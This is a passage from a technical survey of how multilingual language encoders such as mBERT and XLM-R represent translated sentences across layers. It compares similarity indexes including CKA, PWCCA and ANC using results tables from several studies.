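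In the precursor, the source languages became more similar from the bottom of the encoder to the top when the network translated into English, though they were still far from perfectly aligned at the top. The same network provides some evidence on why similarity might fall near the output of mBERT. When it translated one English sentence into many languages, the encoder's vectors for that sentence became less similar with depth, although the inputs differed only in the token naming the target language. Evidently, the need to produce a particular language can separate vectors well before the output, at least in a translation model.

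Singh and colleagues kept the general method but made three changes. They used a model that had not been trained on translations, compared [CLS] vectors instead of averages, and replaced SVCCA with PWCCA. Any of these changes could have made similarity fall across the layers instead of rise.

### Separating the pooling from the index

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Establishing Interlingua in Multilingual Language Models*, first reproduced the falling curve with the original settings, using 15,000 examples and five language pairs. They then switched to mean pooling and calculated four indexes: CCA, PWCCA, linear CKA, and a version of SVCCA that kept 20 components. All four rose with depth, peaked around layer 8 and then declined slightly. The rise was clearest for CKA and SVCCA, which mainly reflect the directions along which sentences differ most. This suggests that the languages' representations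 become similar mainly along those directions.

In Muller and colleagues' results, CKA starts to fall after layer 5, although translations remain easy to match until about layer 8. In Del and Fishel's data, CKA and sentence matching begin to decline at about the same depth. The early fall in CKA may therefore be due to the 1,000 PUD sentences that Muller and colleagues used, or to some other difference between the two set-ups.

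Del and Fishel initially argued that the outcome depended only on pooling, and that only mean pooling was correct. In a revised version of their paper, they tested more combinations, using both [CLS] vectors and mean pooling with each of PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA. They ran these tests on cased mBERT with 10,000 sentence pairs per language, and only [CLS] vectors with PWCCA produced divergence. In their 2022 paper, they accordingly note that changing the index is enough to make Singh's result agree with other work, though elsewhere in that paper they still attribute the conflict to pooling.

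They don't explain why this one combination behaves differently. It may be because PWCCA gives more weight to small directions than CKA does. In the earlier example of sentences with one long axis and one short one, the short axis received 9% of the weight in PWCCA but only about 0.01% in CKA. If the deeper [CLS] vectors agree across languages in a few large directions while gaining many small ones that don't match, PWCCA could fall while CKA rises. Mean pooling might average the small directions away. The divergence would then be a real but minor property of [CLS] vectors.

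Del and Fishel also compared the vectors directly, using cosine similarity and sentence matching. With [CLS] vectors, sentence matching almost never found the right translation at layers 0 to 4. The PWCCA similarity of [CLS] vectors between languages is highest at these same layers, apart from the jump at the end.

At layer 0, the failure is inevitable because [CLS] starts from the same vector for every sentence in every language, so only zeros remain once an index subtracts the mean. At layer 1, [CLS] differs between sentences only because attention has mixed in some information from the other tokens, whose vectors have changed little from their starting values. A high PWCCA at this layer could reflect simple properties that survive translation, such as length, punctuation, numbers and names.

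Del and Fishel explain the falling curve by how the model is trained. It makes its next-sentence prediction from [CLS] at the last layer, so nothing directly pushes the vector to represent the whole input at earlier layers. Attention can spread information about a sentence over any of its token positions, and averaging the token vectors collects it from all of them. They conclude that the curve shows how one token's vector changes across layers and has little to do with how the model represents sentences. The argument is even stronger for XLM-R, which is trained without next-sentence prediction.

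The account is less convincing about the last layer, where Del and Fishel consider [CLS] a valid representation. *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark for transfer between languages, includes a test of finding translated sentences without fine-tuning on translations. [CLS] vectors from the last layer did relatively badly, and averages from layers 6 to 8 did better than those from lower or higher layers. *XTREME* attributes this to [CLS] capturing the abstract meaning of a sentence but losing the details of individual words that distinguish one translation from another. It is also possible that training never required the vector to hold much of the meaning, since a model may be able to decide whether two passages belong together from little more than their topics.

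*ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) provides independent evidence that the early [CLS] vectors contain some information. Rahamim and Belinkov divided XNLI sentences in English, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish into batches of eight. For each batch, they tested whether a similarity index scored its translation higher than ten other batches in the translation's language, which would happen one time in eleven by chance. When the ten other batches were random, CKA on mBERT's [CLS] vectors scored the translation highest 72% of the time at layer 1 and 93% at layer 4.

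However, they are too coarse to tell similar sentences apart. In a harder version of the test, Rahamim and Belinkov chose incorrect sentences whose vectors at that layer were as close as possible to those of the correct ones. They compared CKA with ContraSim, a small network they trained to score translations high and other sentences low. They tested ContraSim on language pairs that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the harder version.

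| Layer | CKA, [CLS] | CKA, mean pooling | ContraSim, [CLS] | ContraSim, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 67.6 | 36.0 | 94.2 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 68.2 | 33.0 | 96.6 |
| 3 | 41.9 | 72.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 76.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 12 | 52.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

At layer 1, the average of the token vectors already identifies the translation most of the time, while the [CLS] vector usually doesn't. From layer 5 onwards, ContraSim identifies the translation almost every time with either pooling method. The accuracy of plain dot products, apparently also computed on [CLS] vectors, rises from 16% at layer 4 to 82% at layer 5. This agrees well with the layers at which Del and Fishel found [CLS] matching close to zero.

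These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that mBERT's representations of the same content in different languages become less similar from the first layer onwards. In the harder test, both CKA and ContraSim identify translations better from the deeper [CLS] vectors than from those of the first four layers, but another trained measure, which was trained only on matching pairs, did best at layers 3 and 4 and worst at layer 12. Rahamim and Belinkov could not include PWCCA because it needs more sentences than the layer has units, and their batches had eight. They also plotted last-layer vectors for ten English and ten Arabic sentences. The original vectors grouped by language, but after ContraSim transformed them, they grouped by meaning. The same vectors can therefore separate the languages clearly and still contain the information needed to match translations, although a trained measure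 may find information that mBERT itself doesn't use.

### Choosing an index because it agrees with other evidence

Del and Fishel justify their method partly by its agreement with studies of how mBERT behaves. They go further in their 2022 paper, where they name their unit-by-unit index average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) and use the rise and fall of similarity across the layers of mBERT and XLM-R as a sanity check. An index fails the check if it doesn't show this pattern.

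It is reasonable to test a new index on a known result, but ANC can't then serve as further evidence that similarity rises and falls in mBERT and XLM-R, since Del and Fishel would have rejected it if it had shown anything else. This is less of a problem for its results on other models, where the pattern was not a condition for accepting the index.

The outside evidence is also only partly independent of CKA. Del and Fishel cite six studies as contradicting Singh, and two of them, by Muller and colleagues and by Wu, Conneau and colleagues, measured similarity with CKA. (For one of the other four, the reference list gives a paper on speech recognition, presumably by mistake.) An argument for CKA based only on its agreement with these studies would therefore be partly circular.

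Muller and colleagues' reset experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a similarity index. Its results are what one would expect if the lower layers bring languages together, but they give much weaker support for the fall in similarity.

Not all the direct evidence favours a shared space. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested mBERT's vectors on finding translated sentences, aligning words, and estimating the quality of machine translations. These tasks compare the vectors directly, without first training a classifier in one language. The vectors were "not very language-neutral", even after fine-tuning intended to make them so. This is evidence against a simple claim that mBERT is an interlingua, but it doesn't support the falling curve, which concerns changes from layer to layer.

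A fairer way to choose an index is to use a test that doesn't compare languages. Rahamim and Belinkov repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on English BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. On two collections of text, CKA succeeded 72% and 77% of the time, SVCCA 47% and 57%, and PWCCA 38% and 55%. The evidence against PWCCA is still mixed, because it did better than CKA in one of Kornblith and colleagues' own tests on translation encoders. The evidence against using [CLS] to represent a sentence in the lower layers is considerably stronger, and it doesn't depend on accepting CKA.

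### Words as the unit, and other ways of pooling

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared the vectors of single words, rather than sentences, with those of their translations. They took 7,000 pairs from bilingual dictionaries for English with German, Finnish, Turkish and Russian. In one setting, they gave the model each word on its own. In another, they averaged the word's vectors over up to 100 sentences that contained it. When the tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

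Linear CKA between the translated words was highest at layers 5 to 8, which Vulić and colleagues explicitly contrast with Singh's result for sentences. They give one range for all their settings. If it holds for words on their own, mixing in information from neighbouring words can't fully explain the rise, since an isolated word has no neighbours apart from the special tokens. The model would also have to turn the pieces of a word into something closer to its meaning. For averaged words in mBERT, English scored higher with German than with Turkish.

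Vulić and colleagues also compared true English–Russian translations with randomly matched English and Russian words, and the translations had much higher scores. The random pairs are essentially a shuffled baseline, which neither Singh and colleagues nor Muller and colleagues report. The difference shows that the word-level similarity depends on the paired words being translations of each other.

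In one test in the same paper, Vulić and colleagues examined how including [CLS] in the average affects word translation. They learned a mapping between the word vectors of two languages from 5,000 pairs, then used it to look up translations of other words. A score of 1 means the correct translation always ranks first. With monolingual BERT models and vectors averaged over all layers, the mean score over ten language pairs was 0.396 without special tokens, 0.357 with [CLS], and 0.340 with both [CLS] and the separator. For mBERT, adding both tokens lowered the score from 0.217 to 0.202. An isolated word may consist of only one or two pieces, so the special tokens make up much of its average. They would matter less in a long sentence, but studies that include them still don't measure exactly the same thing as studies that drop them.

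Mean pooling also has a weakness. Kudugunta and colleagues point out that it amounts to assuming each token in one language is equally likely to correspond to any token in the translation. The dot product of two averages is the average of the dot products between all pairs of tokens, so the few pairs that correspond each get the same weight as any other pair.

Kudugunta and colleagues tried treating each token as a separate data point when comparing English sentences being translated into different languages. The tokens correspond in this case because the English text is the same. The vectors became less similar in higher encoder layers, both when tokens were compared separately and when their vectors were averaged. At the top layer, however, only the averaged vectors diverged, so the unit of comparison affected the result even though the tokens corresponded. Kudugunta and colleagues suspect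 that the token-level result at that layer is an artefact.

Recent studies still differ in how they pool token vectors. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports CKA for mean-pooled sentences, for matched words, and for averages weighted by position. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates CKA from the vector of each input's last token, averages the scores over all language pairs, and uses the layer with the highest average as a candidate for removing knowledge from the model. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token is the only position that can draw on the whole text, but it is still a single position. If another form of pooling put the peak elsewhere, this method would propose changing a different layer.

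### Which languages stand apart

Averages over languages can hide large differences between them, so Del and Fishel calculated CKA for all 378 pairs among 28 languages, using mean pooling. Similarity peaks at layer 7 in XLM-R and at layer 8 in mBERT. At each layer, most pairs have fairly similar scores, but a few score far lower.

In XLM-R, the low scores come mainly from pairs that include Hindi or Urdu, and possibly Swahili or Thai. More languages have low scores in mBERT, and Del and Fishel consider this natural because mBERT is weaker at transfer between languages. Thai is the most distant, and they point out that uncased mBERT was not trained on Thai. A low score for a language absent from training is some evidence that mean-pooled CKA responds to more than punctuation and sentence length.

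The other outliers are harder to explain. Script alone can't account for them, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, like most of the 28 languages. Some might be due to too little training text or to poor translations, since a mistranslated sentence no longer matches its counterpart. Del and Fishel don't separate these possibilities. Hindi and Urdu form a branch of their own when Del and Fishel cluster the languages, so their scores don't mean that the two are unlike each other. This fits the earlier finding by Pires and colleagues that mBERT transfers well from Urdu to Hindi despite the change of script.

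Models with higher CKA don't always transfer better either. Del and Fishel found the rising pattern in six multilingual encoders, including a small version of mBERT and both sizes of XLM-R. Models that transfer better generally had higher CKA, but XLM-R Base had higher CKA than XLM-R Large, which transfers better. They suggest that Large may have dimensions that differ between languages but aren't needed for the tasks. If so, this is another case in which differences between languages lower CKA without affecting transfer.

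Singh and colleagues and Del and Fishel both turned their similarity scores into family trees. The method joins the two most similar languages, treats them as a group, and repeats until all the languages are in one tree. Using PWCCA on [CLS] vectors from layer 6 of mBERT, Singh and colleagues obtained a tree close to the one linguists draw. The Scandinavian languages join each other, then the other Germanic languages, and the Romance languages form a neighbouring group. English falls between the two groups and joins the Romance side at most layers, although linguists class it as Germanic with many borrowings. Del and Fishel's tree, from CKA at layer 7 of XLM-R, also groups the Slavic languages and places the Scandinavian ones near each other.

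Singh and colleagues take their tree as evidence that mBERT divides its space among the languages, while Del and Fishel take a similar tree as evidence of structure within a shared space. The tree can't be used to tell which view is right, because it depends only on which languages are more similar than others. If every score between different languages rose by the same amount, the same languages would join in the same order. A model in which all languages are nearly identical and a model in which they are barely related could therefore produce the same tree.

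Because CKA ignores the language offset, the branches in Del and Fishel's tree must come from related languages arranging the same sentences in more similar patterns. Translation could contribute to this, since a sentence can be translated more closely into a related language. Google Translate also produced the sentences for fourteen of the languages in this dataset, and its quality may vary between language families.

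The changes in Singh's trees across layers fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. The trees from layers 6 to 12 group Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek together, all of which are Turkic languages. The trees from layers 1 to 5 contain more mistakes and often leave Kazakh, which is in Cyrillic script, out of the group. Deeper in the model, similarity evidently depends less on spelling and more on how the languages are related. This is a form of abstraction, though far from an interlingua. Kudugunta and colleagues saw the same change in their translation model, where grouping by script weakened and grouping by family strengthened towards the top of the encoder.

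Singh and colleagues trace the early trees to the shared vocabulary of word pieces. They split the 15,000 examples into word pieces, whole words or single characters, counted how much each pair of languages had in common, and built a tree from each set of counts. The trees differ considerably:

- Word pieces give a tree fairly close to the real families, and almost the same as the trees from mBERT's early layers.
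- Whole words place the Romance and Germanic languages in entirely separate trees.
- Characters combine all the languages in Latin script, whatever their families.

Singh and colleagues conclude that splitting text into word pieces gives the model a strong bias towards discovering how languages are related. The match with the early layers is plausible, since [CLS] at layer 1 is little more than a mixture of information from the word pieces in the input. But they compared ways of splitting text, not models trained with different tokenizers, so their results don't show that another tokenizer would have given mBERT a different structure.

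Other results suggest that shared word pieces are not essential. Many linguists consider Serbian and Croatian one language, but in Kudugunta's data Serbian is in Cyrillic and Croatian in Latin script, so they have no word pieces in common. They are still each other's nearest neighbours in the translation model's input vectors, and they almost coincide at the top of its encoder. That model learned from translations, which could have brought them together. For mBERT, *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (2020) cites a finding by K and colleagues that vocabulary overlap matters little for transfer, while the number of layers matters more. Shared word pieces may therefore explain much of the similarity in the lowest layers, but not why the model can apply what it learns in one language to another.

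## A model whose CKA falls to zero while transfer still works

Linear CKA rises and falls as expected on mBERT and XLM-R, but a low CKA may not always mean that two languages share little. Del and Fishel (2022) trained three multilingual encoders that transfer about equally well between languages, yet in one of them CKA between languages is close to zero throughout the upper half of the model. They use this counterexample to argue for a different index, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which compares languages one neuron at a time.

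### Three encoders that differ in normalisation

All three encoders have the architecture of XLM-R Base, with 12 layers of 768 units. Del and Fishel trained them on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian, and varied only where the network applies layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. For each token, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each number and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each unit by a learned gain and adds a learned shift.

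A transformer layer has two sublayers, attention and the feed-forward network, and each adds its output to a running vector x. The two standard designs place the normalisation (LN) differently:

Post-LN: x → LN(x + Sublayer(x))

Pre-LN: x → x + Sublayer(LN(x))

Post-LN, the original design, rescales the running vector after every sublayer. mBERT and the published XLM-R use it. Pre-LN normalises only the copy that enters the sublayer, so the running vector is a plain sum of everything earlier layers have added. Pre-LN models normalise once more after the last layer to control the size of the output, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains.

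The third design comes from Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*. They found that in Pre-LN models the early layers receive much larger gradients (the signals that adjust the weights during training) than the late ones. NormFormer evens this out with three additions to each Pre-LN layer. It multiplies the output of each attention head by a learned number, normalises the combined attention output before adding it to x, and normalises the activations in the middle of the feed-forward network. Without the bias terms, and with σ for the activation function, the two sublayers become:

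Attention: x → x + LN(ScaledAttention(LN(x)))

Feed-forward: x → x + W₂ · LN(σ(W₁ · LN(x)))

NormFormer is a sound design. Shleifer and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter English masked language models for the same computing time, and NormFormer averaged 85.7 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.8 for Pre-LN.

After fine-tuning on XNLI in English, all three multilingual encoders reach an accuracy of 0.72 in French, where guessing would give 0.33. (XNLI has no Estonian test set, so these scores don't cover transfer to Estonian.) Yet NormFormer's CKA is near zero from layer 6 upwards. Del and Fishel trained the models a second time and got the same result, so it is not due to an unlucky random initialization.

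Other measurements of the NormFormer model disagree with CKA. Sentence matching finds the correct French translation more than half the time, far above chance for a sizeable collection. SVCCA and PWCCA are both between about 0.5 and 0.8. The two languages' vectors clearly share a good deal of structure, and CKA misses nearly all of it.

The CKA score is still correct. A value near zero means that the overall pattern of dot products among the English sentences has little in common with the pattern among their translations. But the languages can still share information that the model can use. As with part-of-speech tagging in mBERT, the few directions that an XNLI classifier needs can agree across languages while contributing almost nothing to CKA.

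Since CKA can fall to zero in this model without any loss of transfer, the moderate decline in mBERT's CKA after layer 5 might also reflect a change in which directions carry the most variance, with little loss of content shared between languages.

### A likely cause that nobody has confirmed

Del and Fishel suspect that CKA falls to zero because of how it uses eigenvalues. Linear CKA weights each pair of principal components by the product of their eigenvalues, so a few components with far more variance than the rest can determine the score almost alone. None of the CCA indexes uses this weighting.

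CKA weights large components heavily because its denominator uses squared eigenvalues. If one component with 12% of the variance in each language were unrelated to anything in the other, CKA would be only 0.07, even if the other 767 components were equal in size and matched perfectly. Most translations would still be nearest neighbours, because the matching components would together outweigh the unrelated one. The suspected cause is therefore consistent with both the sentence-matching result and the higher SVCCA and PWCCA scores.

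The evidence is compatible with the explanation that Del and Fishel tentatively offer, but does not establish it. A direct test would be to remove the largest components from both languages' representations and recalculate CKA. If the explanation is right, the score should recover.

It is also unclear why NormFormer in particular would develop such components. In both plain Pre-LN and NormFormer, nothing rescales the running vector between layers, so a direction can keep growing as successive layers add to it, but only NormFormer's CKA collapses. One or more of NormFormer's three additions must be responsible, perhaps the learned gains it applies to the attention output just before adding it to x. Training versions with one addition removed at a time would help identify the cause.

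### Correlating each unit with itself

ANC avoids eigenvalues altogether. For a layer with d units, let xⱼ be the list of values that unit j takes on the English sentences, and yⱼ the values that the same unit takes on their French translations. Then

ANC(X, Y) = (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(xⱼ, yⱼ)|

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The result lies between 0 and 1, and every unit counts equally, however much or little it varies. The formula assumes that unit j in English corresponds to unit j in French. CKA and CCA make no such assumption.

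For transfer within one multilingual model, it matters whether the same units carry the same information in both languages. A linear classifier on top of a layer computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, where h₁, h₂ and so on are the values of the units. Fine-tuning on English fixes the weights w. Suppose that unit 5 indicates negation in English, but unit 90 indicates it in French. CKA between the two languages could still be perfect, because reordering the units doesn't change it, but the classifier would apply its negation weight to unit 5 and misread the French sentence.

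The earlier four-sentence example shows how much of the problem ANC solves. The English vectors are the corners of a square, and a classifier trained on them outputs yes when the first unit is positive.

| Change that turns English into French | Linear CKA | ANC | Accuracy of the English classifier on French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Quarter turn | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half turn | 1 | 1 | 0% |
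| First axis stretched tenfold | 0.71 | 1 | 100% |

ANC detects the quarter turn, which CKA misses, and is unaffected by the stretching, which doesn't harm the classifier. But like CKA, it misses the language offset: it gives the shifted vectors a perfect score because correlation subtracts each unit's mean. It also gives a perfect score after the half turn, which reverses the sign of both units and makes the classifier wrong every time.

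The absolute value in the formula causes that last failure. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies ANC to the multilingual model Aya Expanse, omits it. That version would score the half turn as −1, but positive and negative units could then cancel out in the average. The absolute value also raises the chance level. On 100 sentences, unrelated units average about 0.08 with it and zero without it.

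ANC cannot compare separately trained models, because a unit in one model does not generally correspond to the unit at the same position in another. Even if two models differed only in the order of their units, ANC would be close to its chance level. Researchers still need CKA or a form of CCA to compare an English-only model with a French-only one.

### How well founded ANC is

Del and Fishel validated ANC partly by checking that it reproduces the rise and fall of similarity in mBERT and XLM-R, then used it to argue that the pattern extends to models up to 85 times the size of mBERT. This check is somewhat circular, and it can't show that ANC is better than CKA, because CKA reproduces the pattern too. The case for preferring ANC rests on the NormFormer result and the reasoning about classifiers.

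That reasoning has its own weakness, because ANC depends on the choice of axes. In a Pre-LN model, we can rotate all the hidden states and adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the rotation, as long as the rotation preserves the average of each vector's units. The new model gives exactly the same outputs in every language, so it transfers equally well. Its CKA is also the same, but its ANC can differ considerably.

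The earlier two-dimensional example, in which two languages agree on a long axis and have unrelated values on a short one, shows how large the effect can be. ANC is 0.50 because one unit correlates perfectly and the other not at all. Rotating both languages by 45 degrees in the same direction raises ANC to 0.99 because the long axis then contributes to both units, even though the relationship between the languages has not changed. The rotated version of ANC also depends mostly on the largest direction, which is the fault that Del and Fishel suspect in CKA.

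A classifier doesn't have this problem, because its weights can rotate along with the vectors. It needs English and French to use the same directions, but those directions don't have to line up with single units. ANC is therefore a stricter and more arbitrary test than transfer requires. This objection is weaker for Post-LN models such as mBERT and XLM-R, where the learned gains scale each unit of the running vector separately, which gives the individual axes some significance.

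Some separate evidence suggests that shared units matter. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) followed BLOOM, a family of multilingual models that predict the next word, through pretraining and measured how much different languages rely on the same neurons. This overlap rose and fell with zero-shot transfer on XNLI and part-of-speech tagging. The correlations between language pairs were strong at every model size and strongest overall in the two smaller models, which have 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Both overlap and transfer could change with the model's general quality during training, so the correlation doesn't show that overlap produces transfer, but it does make it less likely that the correspondence between units is merely an accident of the choice of axes.

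### CKA, SVCCA and ANC as predictors of performance

A more practical test of an index is whether it predicts how well a model does in each language. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *From Neurons to Semantics*, but they had a stake in the outcome because they were introducing their own method, NeuronXA. NeuronXA matches sentences using the neurons inside the feed-forward networks instead of the hidden states. Its score is the share of sentences that are closer to their translation than to any other sentence, in both directions. One version, NASCA, records only whether each neuron is active, and the other, NAVCA, uses the size of the activation.

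Huang and colleagues compared these with CKA, SVCCA, ANC and MEXA, an earlier matching score based on hidden states. They used seven models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters and 100 parallel sentences per language. For each model, they calculated every language's similarity to English and correlated it with the model's results in that language. They measured general performance with m-ARC (school science), m-MMLU (academic knowledge) and Belebele (reading comprehension). They measured transfer with XNLI, after fine-tuning in one language, and with BMLAMA-53, which tests whether a model can apply factual knowledge across languages. The table gives the correlations averaged over the seven models.

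| Index | m-ARC | m-MMLU | Belebele | XNLI | BMLAMA-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVCCA | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ANC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MEXA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| NASCA | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| NAVCA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

CKA is the weakest predictor on all five tasks, and its results vary widely between models. On Belebele, its correlation is 0.93 for OLMo 2 but only 0.35 for Qwen 2.5. ANC and SVCCA both do far better, although SVCCA doesn't compare units one by one. SVCCA is slightly ahead of ANC on Belebele and XNLI and behind it on the other three tasks. The comparison therefore supports Del and Fishel's criticism of CKA more than their argument for comparing units one by one.

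NeuronXA's lead is small. Averaged over the two transfer tasks, NASCA scores 0.860 and ANC 0.854, and on BMLAMA-53 ANC beats both versions of NeuronXA. Huang and colleagues also pooled tokens in a way that suited their method, giving later tokens more weight. They made this the default after finding that it gave the best correlations. In their wider set of nine models, ordinary averaging would have raised MEXA on Belebele from 0.85 to 0.92 and lowered NASCA from 0.96 to 0.93.

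For Llama 3.1, the published baseline figures for CKA, SVCCA and ANC are identical on the two transfer tasks to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving that model out doesn't change the order of the six indexes on transfer. A hundred sentences is also very few for hidden states with thousands of units. As in the earlier studies of transfer, the amount of training text in each language could explain much of the correlation.

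Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), who proposed no index of their own, compared whole models instead of languages in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They used 21 next-word models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged CKA and ANC over all layers and all pairs of ten languages, then fine-tuned each model on five tasks in English and tested it in the other languages. The rank correlation with transfer was 0.84 for ANC and 0.14 for CKA. CKA varied little between models, from 0.58 to 0.73, while ANC ranged from 0.34 to 0.68.

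ANC's advantage comes mostly from differences between families. Without the OPT models, whose training text was mainly English, its correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.64. Holmström and colleagues found that it ranked models within the same family no better than chance (p = 0.40). Of the four indices they tested, only ILO, which is based on the languages of neighbouring tokens, passed this check. Because the five families differ in data, tokenizer and architecture, ANC's correlation of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it seems.

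They attribute CKA's failure to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to crowd into a narrow cone, and argue that the vectors' shared direction inflates the score. This can't be right as it stands, because their CKA formula subtracts the mean first, which removes a shared shift. A related finding of theirs suggests a more plausible cause. In 10 of the 21 models, at most two principal components account for 98% of the variance among token vectors at the layer they examined, even after centring. If the variance among sentence averages is similarly concentrated, CKA reflects little besides those components. This would be the same weakness that may have affected NormFormer, except that here the dominant components would have to agree fairly well across languages, since CKA stays above 0.5.

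Their appendix also contains new cases like NormFormer's, including some in which ANC is the index that fails. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each index at the layer where that index had peaked in the original model. The table shows three of the 105 combinations of model and task. XQuAD is a question-answering task scored by F1, and the other scores are accuracies. All scores are averaged over languages other than English.

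| Model and task | Change in CKA | Change in ANC | Score in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-7.5B, XNLI | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| XGLM-564M, XQuAD | −0.01 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B, XNLI | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.85 |

Each of these scores is the best in the model's family on that task, and Qwen3-14B has the best XNLI score of all 21 models. CKA, ANC or both can therefore drop sharply at a layer in a model that still transfers well. Such drops are unusual, since the median change was about 0.01 for either index. The measurements also cover only one layer per index, so similarity may have stayed high at other layers. But the drops show that ANC is also subject to the kind of failure that led Del and Fishel to propose it.

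## Models trained on one language at a time

A multilingual encoder processes every language with the same weights, but CKA can also be high between models that share none. Researchers have tested this by giving English sentences to a model trained only on English, giving the translations to a model trained only on another language, such as French, and calculating CKA between the two. The scores are far above chance, and in one study they were only slightly lower than those inside a bilingual model. High CKA between languages is therefore weaker evidence for language-neutral features than it first appears.

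### How much the languages of one model must share

Wu and colleagues first asked how much two languages must share in a single model before a task learned in one carries over to the other. They trained encoders with eight layers of 768 units on Wikipedia text in English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese), without translations. They then varied what the two languages shared, fine-tuned on English and tested on the other language.

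To remove shared vocabulary, they marked every word with its language, so that "DNA" in an English text and "DNA" in a French one became unrelated tokens. To remove shared weights, they gave each language its own copy of the lower layers and shared only the layers above. The first row of the table gives the average score over the three languages with nothing changed, and the other rows give the change from that average in points.

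| Change to the bilingual encoder | XNLI | NER | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 68.1 | 52.9 |
| Web text instead of Wikipedia for the second language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No shared vocabulary | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Separate token vectors | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Separate token vectors and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

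Removing the shared vocabulary lowers XNLI accuracy by about one point, while separating the first six layers lowers it by 22.6 points. When the token vectors are also separate, accuracy is 35.8% in Russian and 34.4% in Chinese, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, but 51.6% in French.

The large drops may overstate the importance of shared weights. During fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues froze the language-specific layers, so a model with six of them had only two layers left to learn the task. That restriction could account for some of the 22.6-point drop. English scores for the same models would help show whether it does, but the published results cover only the other three languages.

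The small drop from giving each language its own copy of layers 1 to 3 is more informative, because it seems to conflict with the reset experiment on mBERT, where resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered an English parser's score in other languages by almost 16 points. The two results are compatible if the lower layers must have learned to process the second language but need not use the same weights for both. Resetting a layer erases what it learned about both languages. Separate copies keep what was learned, and both copies had to produce input for the same upper layers during pretraining.

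K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, reached the same conclusion about vocabulary with a different method. They shifted the code of every character in the English Wikipedia by a large constant. The result, "Fake-English", has the grammar and word order of English but shares no characters with any other language. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered XNLI accuracy by 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in Hindi.

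Word order mattered more. When K and colleagues heavily scrambled the word order in both languages' pretraining text, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. They take this as evidence that transfer depends on structure the languages share. But a model pretrained on scrambled sentences may also be worse at every language, including the one it was fine-tuned on, so the drop probably has more than one cause.

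### Bilingual, monolingual and untrained encoders

If two languages can have similar representations without sharing a vocabulary or lower layers, they may also have them without sharing a model. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained a separate eight-layer encoder for each of English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They mean-pooled the representations of translated XNLI sentences and calculated linear CKA between English and each other language at every layer. They made the same measurement in their bilingual encoders.

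The baseline is the CKA similarity between the trained English encoder and an untrained encoder that processes the other language with random weights. Unlike shuffling, this control keeps the translations paired. The untrained encoder also gives each word piece its own random vector, so two French sentences that share many words still get similar average vectors. The baseline therefore includes any similarity due to words that recur across sentences, and similarity above the baseline comes from training.

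The bilingual encoders scored only slightly higher than the pairs of monolingual ones, and the untrained encoders scored lowest. The bilingual encoders' advantage also shrank as the languages became more distant. If shared weights were the main source of similarity, they would probably help distant languages at least as much as close ones. Vocabulary might explain the pattern, since French shares many word pieces with English and Chinese shares few, and a shared word piece starts from the same vector in both languages.

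Vulić and colleagues found a similar result for single words. They compared separate BERT models for English, German, Finnish, Turkish and Russian, and corresponding layers represented translated words in similar patterns. Multilingual BERT had higher CKA scores, but the separate models were much better at word translation once a mapping connected them. The model with higher CKA was again not the more useful one, although each monolingual model also had the advantage of devoting all its capacity to one language.

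### A peak in the first layers

In this study, Wu and colleagues found the highest similarity in the first few layers and lower similarity in the last ones, in both bilingual and monolingual encoders. Later papers cite the study for a different layer profile. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, a dissertation that includes the same experiment, Wu (2022) adds that the final few layers are the least similar and suggests word prediction as the reason.

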